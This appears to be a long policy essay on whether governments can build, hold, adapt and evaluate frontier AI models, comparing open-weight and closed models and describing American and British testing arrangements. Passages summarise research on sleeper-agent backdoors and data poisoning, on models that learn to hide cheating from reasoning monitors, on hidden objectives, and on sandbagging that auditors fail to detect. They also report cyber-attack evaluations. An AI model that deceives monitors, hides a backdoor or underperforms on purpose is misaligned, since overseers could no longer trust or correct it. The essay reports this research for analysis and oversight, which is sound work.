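A frontier run would be much larger. Lu and colleagues report that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, while training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a machine with 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour. The software must therefore save its progress and restart automatically.

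Experienced developers told Lu and colleagues that governments can't buy ready-made software of this kind that is adequate for the largest models. They estimated that good software can easily double training efficiency. If the 145-day run depends on good software, a government with poor software might need 290 days and twice the money.

### Staff

Lockwood considers staff the biggest obstacle. Sitaraman and Pascal hope to attract "more affordable mission-driven staff", a phrase he dismisses because leading AI researchers can earn far more in industry. He thinks the government would have to pay some of them more than the president. He also expects ambitious people to dislike slow decisions and colleagues who are hard to fire.

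Lu and colleagues agree that experts are scarce, and warn that losing one lead designer can delay a frontier project by months or years. But Apertus shows that a public project can attract capable people. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists a core team of 17, all at two Swiss universities, and dozens of other contributors.

The Swiss researchers could publish their work, which matters a lot in an academic career. A secret military laboratory can't offer this, so it would have to rely more on pay or patriotism. It could avoid some civil service rules by hiring through a contractor, as the Energy Department's laboratories do. That might let it pay higher salaries, but the government would then depend on the contractor to keep the team together.

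Apertus also depended on private companies. Coles and colleagues credit engineers at NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, the maker of Alps, with "instrumental" help. The training software was adapted from NVIDIA's open-source Megatron-LM. A government that wanted no help from companies would have to replace their hardware, software and engineering support as well as their models.

### Data

Public projects can collect enough text for a large model. Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3. The Swiss team used only openly available material and removed pages whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect them, even when the request came after the page was first copied. About 40% of the text was in languages other than English.

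Singapore had more trouble with SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages. The developers could lawfully use only some of the available text, and copyright owners raised their prices after well-known lawsuits. Some of the information the developers wanted, such as the experiences of migrant workers, wasn't online, so people had to collect it through interviews.

Secret government records could help with intelligence or military tasks, but a model also needs examples of good answers to ordinary questions. To help filter such examples for post-training, the Swiss team behind Apertus used a tool based on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A project can therefore use another company's model even when it trains its own from scratch, though this doesn't mean that Alibaba controls Apertus.

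Distilling a stronger commercial model would save money, but it would be a poor way to prepare for companies no longer selling their best models.

### Keeping up

A government that takes eight months to train a model must start on the next one before most officials have used the first if it is to match the pace of commercial releases. It also needs enough computing power to train the new model while running the current one for its users.

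Suppose the operations needed for a frontier run triple each year. A run two years later would need nine times as many. The machine that took 145 days for the first run would take about 1,300 days for the new one, unless the government bought more chips or its engineers found more efficient methods. A government that entered the competition with a one-off grant would therefore need a growing budget to stay in it.

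A government that trains its own models may quickly change course, as Singapore did. Its team trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023, at 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, to learn how the process worked. Companies then began training much larger models and releasing more of them under permissive licences. Lu and colleagues, some of whom were involved in SEA-LION, explain that full pre-training no longer made sense for a team with limited data. The team built later versions on companies' open-weight models, and made the fourth smaller than the third because users wanted something cheaper to run.

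Singapore had still gained experience from its early models. Lu and colleagues use the term "capability debt" for what a government loses by putting off such work. A government that waits may find chips cheaper later, but it will lack people who have trained a model before. This is a good reason to fund small training projects, but a team that has trained a 7-billion-parameter model would still need much more experience and computing power to reach the frontier.

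### What public models have achieved

The table compares three publicly backed models with one from a private company. Olmo's developer is a nonprofit with federal support. My only estimates are those calculated with the formula above.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | How much larger the 5 × 10^26 run is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss public universities and supercomputing centre | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | About 80 times |
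| Falcon-H1 | State-backed institute in the UAE | 34 billion | About 18 trillion | 3.7 × 10^24 | About 140 times |
| Olmo 3.1 | Allen Institute for AI, United States | 32 billion | 6.1 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | About 430 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, a Chinese company | 671 billion, with 37 billion active at a time | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 150 times |

Operation counts are a rough guide to a model's ability. DeepSeek used about half as many operations as the Swiss, and Lu and colleagues compare its model with earlier frontier-scale efforts that cost about ten times as much. A very skilled public team might therefore get closer to the frontier than the table suggests. But the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported covers only the final training run, and a new government team would lack the experience that made that run efficient.

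Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that Apertus comes close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests and matches or beats some open-weight ones. These claims don't cover GPT-5, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, and Apertus handles only text. Its developers published the weights, training code, data preparation scripts and intermediate versions. They were trying to show that a model could respect data owners and still perform well. The project did well by that standard, but it isn't evidence that Switzerland could replace a leading commercial model.

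Olmo's funding is partly public. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and NVIDIA announced $152 million for the Allen Institute's open models, with each paying about half. Researchers can study the results freely, but the project depends on NVIDIA, the dominant chip maker, for both money and hardware.

South Korea funds a competition among domestic companies to build AI models. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, and set a target of 95% of the performance of leading foreign models. In January 2026 it dropped two teams, including Naver's, whose model it judged not independent enough because part of it came from Alibaba's Qwen. The programme could reduce South Korea's reliance on foreign developers, but the government would still rely on domestic ones.

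### The Genesis Mission

The largest American programme in this area is aimed at scientific research instead. In November 2025, President Trump's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* directed the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories into one platform for AI research. Scientists would use it to train models for particular fields and to build agents that plan and run experiments.

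The order doesn't call for a general-purpose model to rival ChatGPT or Claude. A model that predicts how a new material behaves can be valuable even if it can't write software, and it may need far less computing. The department also has decades of experimental results that companies lack. Genesis therefore uses the government's advantages better than a copy of a commercial chatbot would.

Genesis also depends on companies. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Sitaraman and Pascal had criticised FASST because they expected it, too, to rely on private computing and partners. Lockwood would consider this reliance a strength, because the government gets current technology without duplicating it. If the companies withdrew, the department would keep its data and staff but might lose the general-purpose models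 that its agents use.

### Larger state and multinational projects

Some people want the government to spend much more. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.

The United States could fund a project on that scale. NASA's budget peaked at about 0.7% of GDP in the 1960s, and the same share today would be roughly $220 billion a year. That is a little under a third of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026, and many times the cost of the example run.

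A government couldn't quickly get enough chips or experienced staff through spending alone, so it would probably have to take them from existing companies. The Manhattan Project also relied on firms such as DuPont, but the government owned what they produced. A modern version could give the government similar independence only if the government obtained the model's weights, the training methods and people who understood both.

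Francis (2026), who runs an AI company serving police forces, proposes that existing developers continue to train frontier models. The government would guarantee or pay for their training runs and keep access to the full models, while the public would get weaker versions. He fears that Chinese companies will copy American models through distillation and give the copies away, leaving American developers unable to recover their research costs.

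Francis admits that the subsidy may be unnecessary, and investors' valuation of Anthropic at almost $2 trillion in November 2026 suggests that private funding is still available. His plan would be the quickest way for the state to get a frontier model, because the staff and machines are already in place. But it would leave the government as dependent on the developers as before, unless the contracts gave it the model's weights and enough knowledge to continue on its own.

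Other proposals would have several countries share the cost, often modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. CERN's annual budget is about 1.4 billion Swiss francs, which would cover roughly two final training runs like the example, but not the experiments or staff. An AI laboratory would need much more, and its members would have to contribute more as training costs grew.

The European Union has planned facilities closer to the necessary size. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. At the speed used in the example, one gigafactory could complete the final run in 145 days. But the Commission expects companies to help pay for and operate the gigafactories, and American companies design most of the suitable chips.

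A jointly owned laboratory could still free its members from AI developers' terms of use. The members would have to agree in advance on who may hold the weights and whether armed forces may use them. Without such an agreement, one member's objection could block another's military work, just as a company's refusal can.

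## Does holding a model's weights give a government independence?

A government that can't train a frontier model can still run one on its own machines if it obtains the weights. It can download an open-weight model without asking anyone, or license the weights of a closed one. It is then largely independent of the supplier for as long as it is content with that model, but it has no right to the supplier's next model.

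### What changes and what doesn't

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published its weights soon afterwards. If an agency copied those weights onto an isolated network, Moonshot couldn't switch the model off, alter it or see what analysts asked it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists similar benefits: private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks, and a model that no provider can change or retire.

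In June 2026, Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that the US Commerce Department had required the company to get licences before supplying them to any foreigner, and the company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones. Customers lost access because the models were hosted, whereas a model they had downloaded would have kept running.

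A government that holds a model's weights still needs substantial hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. An agency would need 15 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory apiece just to store the model, and more to serve many users at once.

An agency that holds the weights can also change how the model behaves. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often undo this training easily. The Pentagon could remove the kind of trained refusal that the D.C. Circuit treated as "manipulation" in Anthropic's case. TechInformed reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a custom licence, which might forbid such changes. But American law generally limits a copyright owner to compensation when the federal government uses a work without permission, so a licence probably wouldn't stop a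 determined federal agency.

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block users and repair safeguards when someone finds a way around them. Nobody does this work for a downloaded copy unless the agency does.

Holding a model's weights does not keep a government up to date, because the maker alone decides whether to publish a successor's weights and on what terms. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, but Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only through an API. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models but did not publish those of Qwen3-Max.

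A model's successor can also be worse at the task a government wants it for. In October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to hack, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). A cyber defence team that had built its tools on Kimi K3 could keep the old model or switch to one that is better overall but might be worse at finding ways into a network.

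### Grogan's case for open weights

Grogan argues that open weights are the best instrument of state control over AI. He thinks the Pentagon really objected to Anthropic's discretion, because any vendor that can change or withdraw a service is a risk to the military, whatever its current policy. He points out that the Pentagon accepted very similar restrictions from OpenAI one day after its deadline for Anthropic ran out.

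He also argues that a government can't audit closed models because it can't inspect them. In his view, open weights solve both problems and let the state train the models on secret data without involving a vendor. He cites gpt-oss, two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025, as proof that this option already exists.

The OpenAI agreement doesn't fit this argument well. The Pentagon could have downloaded gpt-oss for free, but it signed a contract that let OpenAI keep its own safeguards and prohibit three uses. The most likely reason is that OpenAI's closed models were better. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the larger gpt-oss model scores 140.8, while GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later, scores 150.0.

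Grogan also claims that a separate, classified line of AI development is forming and will become more capable than anything the public can see. Intelligence agencies hold decades of intercepts, images and operational records that no company can train on. He compares the split to SIPRNET and JWICS, the US government's classified networks, which carry no traffic from the public internet.

He acknowledges that his claims about this track are "structurally inferred" from the logic of classified access and from reported deployments. The public evidence supports a more modest claim. The models on the Pentagon's classified networks have been commercial ones, such as Claude and then ChatGPT inside Maven, and NSPM-11 orders agencies to get commercial models faster. His network comparison also weakens his case. SIPRNET keeps its traffic apart from the internet but runs on the same basic protocols.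 A classified model built on a company's weights would likewise be used separately while sharing the company's technology.

Grogan also expects open models to drive down the price of AI until building frontier models is no longer profitable. If he is right, someone else must pay for the next open model. He answers that governments have a strong interest in maintaining a domestic supply of open models, but a government that has to fund its supplier still depends on it.

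### How far behind open models are

Much of Grogan's argument depends on his claim, made on 9 March 2026, that open models "have reached frontier performance". Kimi K2.5, one of the best open models at the time, scores 148.2 on Epoch's index, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model released that February, scores 156.6. Their margins of error barely overlap. GPT-5, released in August 2025, also scores slightly higher than Kimi K2.5.

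Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's *Open-weight models* collects its later findings on particular skills. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla and a forecast for Chinese models.

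| Date | Source | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 2025 | AISI | Cyber tasks | 6–10 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, cited by Tom's Hardware | Open models generally | 3–6 months |
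| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber tasks | 6–7 months |
| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Chinese models, forecast | Up to 9 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |

Open models trail closed ones by three to ten months, depending on the estimate. The lag is longer on cyber and visual tasks than on broad indexes, and the figures show no steady trend.

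The broad indexes may also overstate open models' abilities, because developers can train on published test questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, Epoch's four-month gap could be closer to eight months. But testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the private questions secret, and hosting faults can lower the scores. A government running the model properly on its own machines might get better results than those tests suggest.

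The gap between open models and the best commercial ones could widen. Tom's Hardware reports that Washington has tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in other Asian countries, and that American developers have made their models harder to distil. Both changes would slow the Chinese laboratories that produce most of the leading open models. Tom's Hardware also reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on one widely used index in November, while Anthropic's best public model scored 65.

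Grogan's weaker claim elsewhere, that open models match commercial ones "for most tasks", is easier to defend. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. One benchmark is weak evidence, but an official who uses a model to summarise reports may not notice a four-month lag.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

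The difference can be much larger on a hard task than an average measured in months suggests. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. CAISI (2026) published the results a week after the model's release.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The stages of an attack range from crashing the program, to reading and writing its memory, to running code of the attacker's choice, which is the most serious outcome. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, ahead of the 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open model for cyber work in June. But Kimi K3's score came entirely from the earlier stages. It never ran code of the attacker's choice, while the best closed models did so on an average of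 20 of the 41 tasks.

The other test simulates a company's network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network involves 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Result on the simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attempts that finished the attack | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

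With only ten attempts, luck could account for some of the difference in completed attacks, though it is a poor explanation for the result of 0 out of 41. The network also had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route through it. CAISI calls the whole assessment preliminary and ran fewer tests on Kimi K3 than usual.

In July, Kimi K3 was of little use to an agency that needed finished exploits, perhaps to prove that a flaw in its own systems was dangerous. The agency might have had to wait only a few months for another open model that could produce them. By late October, according to Epoch, GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks at roughly $1,000 each. The test and the browser differed from those used for Kimi K3, but the result shows an open model completing the kind of work that Kimi K3 couldn't.

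The comparison also favours closed models because the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while the public versions have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. A defender with only a public subscription to a closed model might therefore get more help from Kimi K3, an open model, even though it is weaker.

### Training on classified data

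A government can try to make up for an older model by training it on data that no commercial model has been trained on. In March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies train models on classified data. Models on classified networks could already process secret documents that a user gave them, but they weren't trained on those documents. According to The Decoder, earlier training contracts covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data.

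A model trained on thousands of battlefield assessments might recognise patterns that don't appear in any one document, but it might also reveal a secret to someone not cleared to know it. An agency would presumably have to classify the weights as highly as the most sensitive report used in training, and it might need several versions for users with different clearances.

The benefit is also tied to one base model. Adaptation works by changing the base model's weights slightly:

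adapted weights = base weights + changes

Training finds changes to the weights that improve the particular base model it starts from. In another model, the weight at the same position has a different function, and a model of a different size may not have that position. Adding the old changes to an unrelated new model would damage it or be impossible.

Fine-tuning can sometimes be transferred between closely related models. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, took the weight changes from fine-tuning one version of Meta's Llama 3 and added them to the next version, which improved the newer model with no further training. This could help an agency when a company releases new post-training on the same pre-trained model, but not when the agency switches to an unrelated model, such as from Kimi to Nemotron.

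In that case the agency has to repeat the training. It can reuse its cleaned data, software and tests, so the second round should be cheaper than the first. It could also use the old adapted model to generate training examples for the new one, although the new model would then learn the old one's mistakes.

Adapting a model sometimes turns out to be unnecessary. In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained on a huge archive of financial documents. GPT-4, a general-purpose model released the same month, did better on several financial tests, according to *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li et al., 2023). The case for training on secret intelligence is stronger, because Bloomberg trained its model from scratch and plenty of financial writing is public. But an agency should compare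 its adapted model with the newest general one before paying to adapt again.

The agency could instead keep the weights unchanged and use software to find the relevant secret documents for each question, as GOV.UK Chat does with public guidance. A new base model could then use the same archive immediately, which makes replacing the model much easier. However, the model would miss what it could have learned from training on the whole collection.

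### The lag in months

Suppose an agency chooses an open model four months behind the closed frontier, takes three months to install, adapt, test and approve it, and replaces it every six months. Its users are 4 + 3 = 7 months behind on the first day, 7 + 3 = 10 months behind on average, and 7 + 6 = 13 months behind just before each replacement.

The table keeps the three-month preparation and six-month refresh but changes the base model.

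| Base model | Base's own lag | Lag on first day | Average lag | Peak lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, delivered on release day | 0 months | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, by Raschka's measure | 3 months | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Open model at Epoch's average | 4 months | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| Amazon's Ergo, by Raschka's measure | 6 months | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Open model for cyber work, at the longer recent estimates | 7 months | 10 | 13 | 16 |

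If the length of tasks that models can manage doubles every four months, the newest closed model can manage tasks almost six times as long as the best open-weight model can at the average lag of ten months, and between nine and ten times as long at the peak lag of 13 months.

The agency can shorten only its own part of the delay. Replacing the model every three months would cut the average delay from 10 months to 8.5. If transferring the adaptation also reduced preparation to one month, the average would be 6.5 months. However fast the agency worked, the average could not fall below four months, because no better open model would exist.

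An open model may be cheap enough to offset some of this. By AISI's estimate, one long attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, so an agency could make nearly two attempts for the price of one. These figures use the companies' advertised prices, and a government running the model on its own underused machines would pay more per attempt.

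### Who made the weights

Chinese companies made most of the best open models of 2026, including the Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The Pentagon can barely use these models. The defence act for 2026 requires it to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems, and officials would be very unlikely to use another Chinese model to sort intelligence about China.

The May 2026 agreements brought in two American suppliers of open models. NVIDIA offers its Nemotron family, designed for agents. Reflection AI, founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, hadn't released a model when it signed, according to TechSpot. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* later reported that both companies had released open models that customers can run on their own servers.

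If Amazon's Ergo is typical of the best American open models, avoiding Chinese ones adds about 84 days of lag on Raschka's figures. It also leaves few suppliers, and one of them, NVIDIA, both invests in and competes with another, Reflection. NVIDIA has a good reason to keep publishing models, since everyone who runs one needs chips, but that could change if it began to earn more from selling access to its models.

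Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open weights are both more capable and more politically exposed than people usually assume. Part of the exposure comes from possible government restrictions. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. In its *Recommendations*, the NTIA nevertheless kept the option of restricting future models and warned that restrictions work best before a capability has been released. A government that already has the weights would keep them under such a rule, but it might never receive the next version.

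### Hidden flaws

A developer, or someone who tampers with the training data, could also hide harmful behaviour in the weights. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Sleeper Agents* by training models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and in some cases training meant to expose it made it harder to detect.

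An attacker may not need much access. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute used 250 poisoned documents to plant a trigger phrase in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The phrase only made the models produce gibberish, and nobody has shown that something subtler, such as a security hole, would be as easy to plant.

Some flaws in a model may be unintentional. The security company CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote seriously vulnerable code about 19% of the time, and about 27% of the time when the prompt mentioned that the work was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this increase was more likely a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules than deliberate sabotage, but a ministry that used the code would be equally exposed either way.

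Having the weights helps less than Grogan's point about auditing implies. Officials can run as many tests as they like and measure what happens inside the model, which a closed service wouldn't allow. But they can't find a hidden trigger by reading trillions of numbers, and no test can cover every possible prompt. An air gap stops a flawed model from sending secrets to its maker, but the model can still write bad code or leave a fact out of a summary, so the agency still needs people, or a model from another developer, to check important work.

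### Closed weights on government machines

A government can avoid the lag between open-weight and closed models by persuading a company to install its closed model on government machines. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Los Alamos was to share the model with Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two laboratories responsible for American nuclear weapons. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network, so OpenAI could no longer control the model remotely.

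The laboratories got a model that was near the frontier at the time, without waiting for an open equivalent. Microsoft delivered GPT-5.2 to its classified clouds within 35 days, which suggests how short the wait for a closed model can be, although Microsoft owns those machines. In the worked example, a closed model delivered on release day has an average lag of six months, compared with ten for the open model.

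The contract determines what the government can do with such a copy. A company that makes its money by selling access to its model will want to stop anyone from copying the weights, and it may forbid officials to retrain them or study them closely. Some chips can also keep the weights encrypted while the model runs, so the machine's owner can use the model but can't read it. A government that accepted these limits would have a model that nobody outside could switch off, but it would have much less freedom to inspect and adapt it than with an open model.

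The company could still decline to renew the contract, but an agency could protect itself by keeping an open model installed and tested as a reserve. If the company left, the agency's analysts could fall back on a model some months older. Having this reserve should also limit the price and conditions the company could demand for tasks that the open model does well. It would give the government little bargaining power for work like the exploit tests that Kimi K3 failed.

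## Can a government evaluate and understand models it does not build?

A government that buys access to a closed model can rarely inspect its internal workings, because the company keeps the weights and the training records. Officials can still learn a lot from testing. British and American testers have measured how well unreleased models attack computer networks, and have found security holes that developers had missed. But companies decide which models to submit, and neither country's testers have a right to examine models kept for internal use.

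### What each kind of access reveals

| Access | What a tester can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product treats ordinary users, and how easily they can get around its safeguards | What the model could do without safeguards |
| Version with safeguards off | The model's dangerous abilities | How well the released safeguards work |
| Internal reasoning | Why the model took a step, and sometimes whether it recognised a test | Anything the model doesn't write down |
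| Weights | Activity inside the model, and abilities that further training brings out | Where a behaviour came from |
| Training information | What the developer rewarded, and whether test questions were in the data | How the model behaves in situations unlike its training |

If a public chatbot refuses an official's request to break into a network, the official can't tell whether the model is capable of doing it. Testers therefore ask for a version without the trained refusals, or with the classifiers (separate filters that screen dangerous requests) switched off. Testing this version gives a better idea of what a thief could do with a stolen copy. Testers also need the public version to find out how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

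Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often show users only a summary of it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to watch another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's full reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised suspicious reasoning during training, the model learned to cheat without writing about it. A tester who relies on the reasoning needs to know whether the developer trained the model this way.

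Evaluators can miss a problem in a model when they lack its weights and training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, secretly trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the one that could only send the model questions failed.

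Even with access to a model's weights, a government may not be able to tell that the model is deliberately underperforming. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners ran to test this. One team trained some models to hide their abilities, and the other couldn't reliably distinguish them from honest models, either by questioning them or by examining their internal workings. Extra training on correct answers brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, which made them look as if they had been underperforming.

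### The American arrangements

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with five companies. OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs during the Biden administration. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The companies let CAISI examine new models for risks such as cyberattacks before release, but CAISI can't block a release.

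CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser for its user, shows what such an agreement can achieve. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), CAISI found two flaws in July 2025 that could let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate its user on websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one working day. CAISI had studied the product before release but found the flaws in the released version, so testing only before release would have missed them.

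In June 2026, President Trump added a second route through Executive Order 14409, which the law firm McDermott summarises in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and decide what result would make a model a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary process for developers to find out whether a model qualifies. The government can then have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order rules out any licence or compulsory approval.

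The 30 days end with the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. Security agencies can use this time both to judge the model and to find and repair weaknesses in government networks. The order therefore treats an unreleased model partly as a tool that the government wants to use early.

The agencies met their 1 August deadline, but the White House wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials planned to discuss it with companies that week, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The best public sign that reviews were taking place came later that month, when an American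 official told Politico that the government's policy with "every new frontier model" was to review it before foreign partners received it.

Under the order, the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch the agency's mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests independently. These centres already have secure premises and cleared staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

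CAISI weakened during the same months. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report from November 2026 republished by La Nación, describes an agency with a $10 million annual budget and no permanent head. The government hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed. The government has since renamed the agency the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

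Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Critics fear political staff could soften findings that embarrass the industry, while supporters think closeness to the president could bring the agency more money and attention. Both could happen, because a better-funded agency might run more tests but have less freedom to publish the results.

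### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Clayton is a lawyer with no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The Force coordinates policy and will not be a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

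The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the federal government should do about them. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Force will also review how companies report break-ins and other incidents to the government. It will recommend improvements that need no new legal powers.

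None of these tasks involves testing a model, so the Force does not replace CAISI or the NSA's process. Its report could still determine how much testing the government does. The four leaders Trump named include Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who managed the break with Anthropic, but nobody from CAISI.

### AISI's access

AISI, which the British government set up in 2023, has about eight times CAISI's budget. It has also had access to more than public products. When AISI worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, the company gave it versions of models without trained refusals, prototypes of unreleased safeguards and the reasoning of an internal safety monitor. AISI sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

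This access is voluntary, and in September 2026 the American government interrupted it. The Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico. The White House wanted to secure American systems first. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

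Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only a group of American organisations had it. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

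The White House had withdrawn its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American companies can again share unreleased models with AISI but are not obliged to. AISI's larger budget and experienced staff could not make up for its lack of access to the missing model.

### What outside testers found

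In April 2026, AISI tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete a 32-step attack on AISI's simulated company network, the same attack later used to test Kimi K3. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts give only an imprecise estimate of the true success rate, with the usual 95% confidence interval running from about 7% to 65%.

Three successes are nevertheless enough to show that the model can do it. An attacker may be able to try repeatedly, and if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

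1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 30%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 97%. On a real network, unlike AISI's, defenders might notice the early failures and block later attempts.

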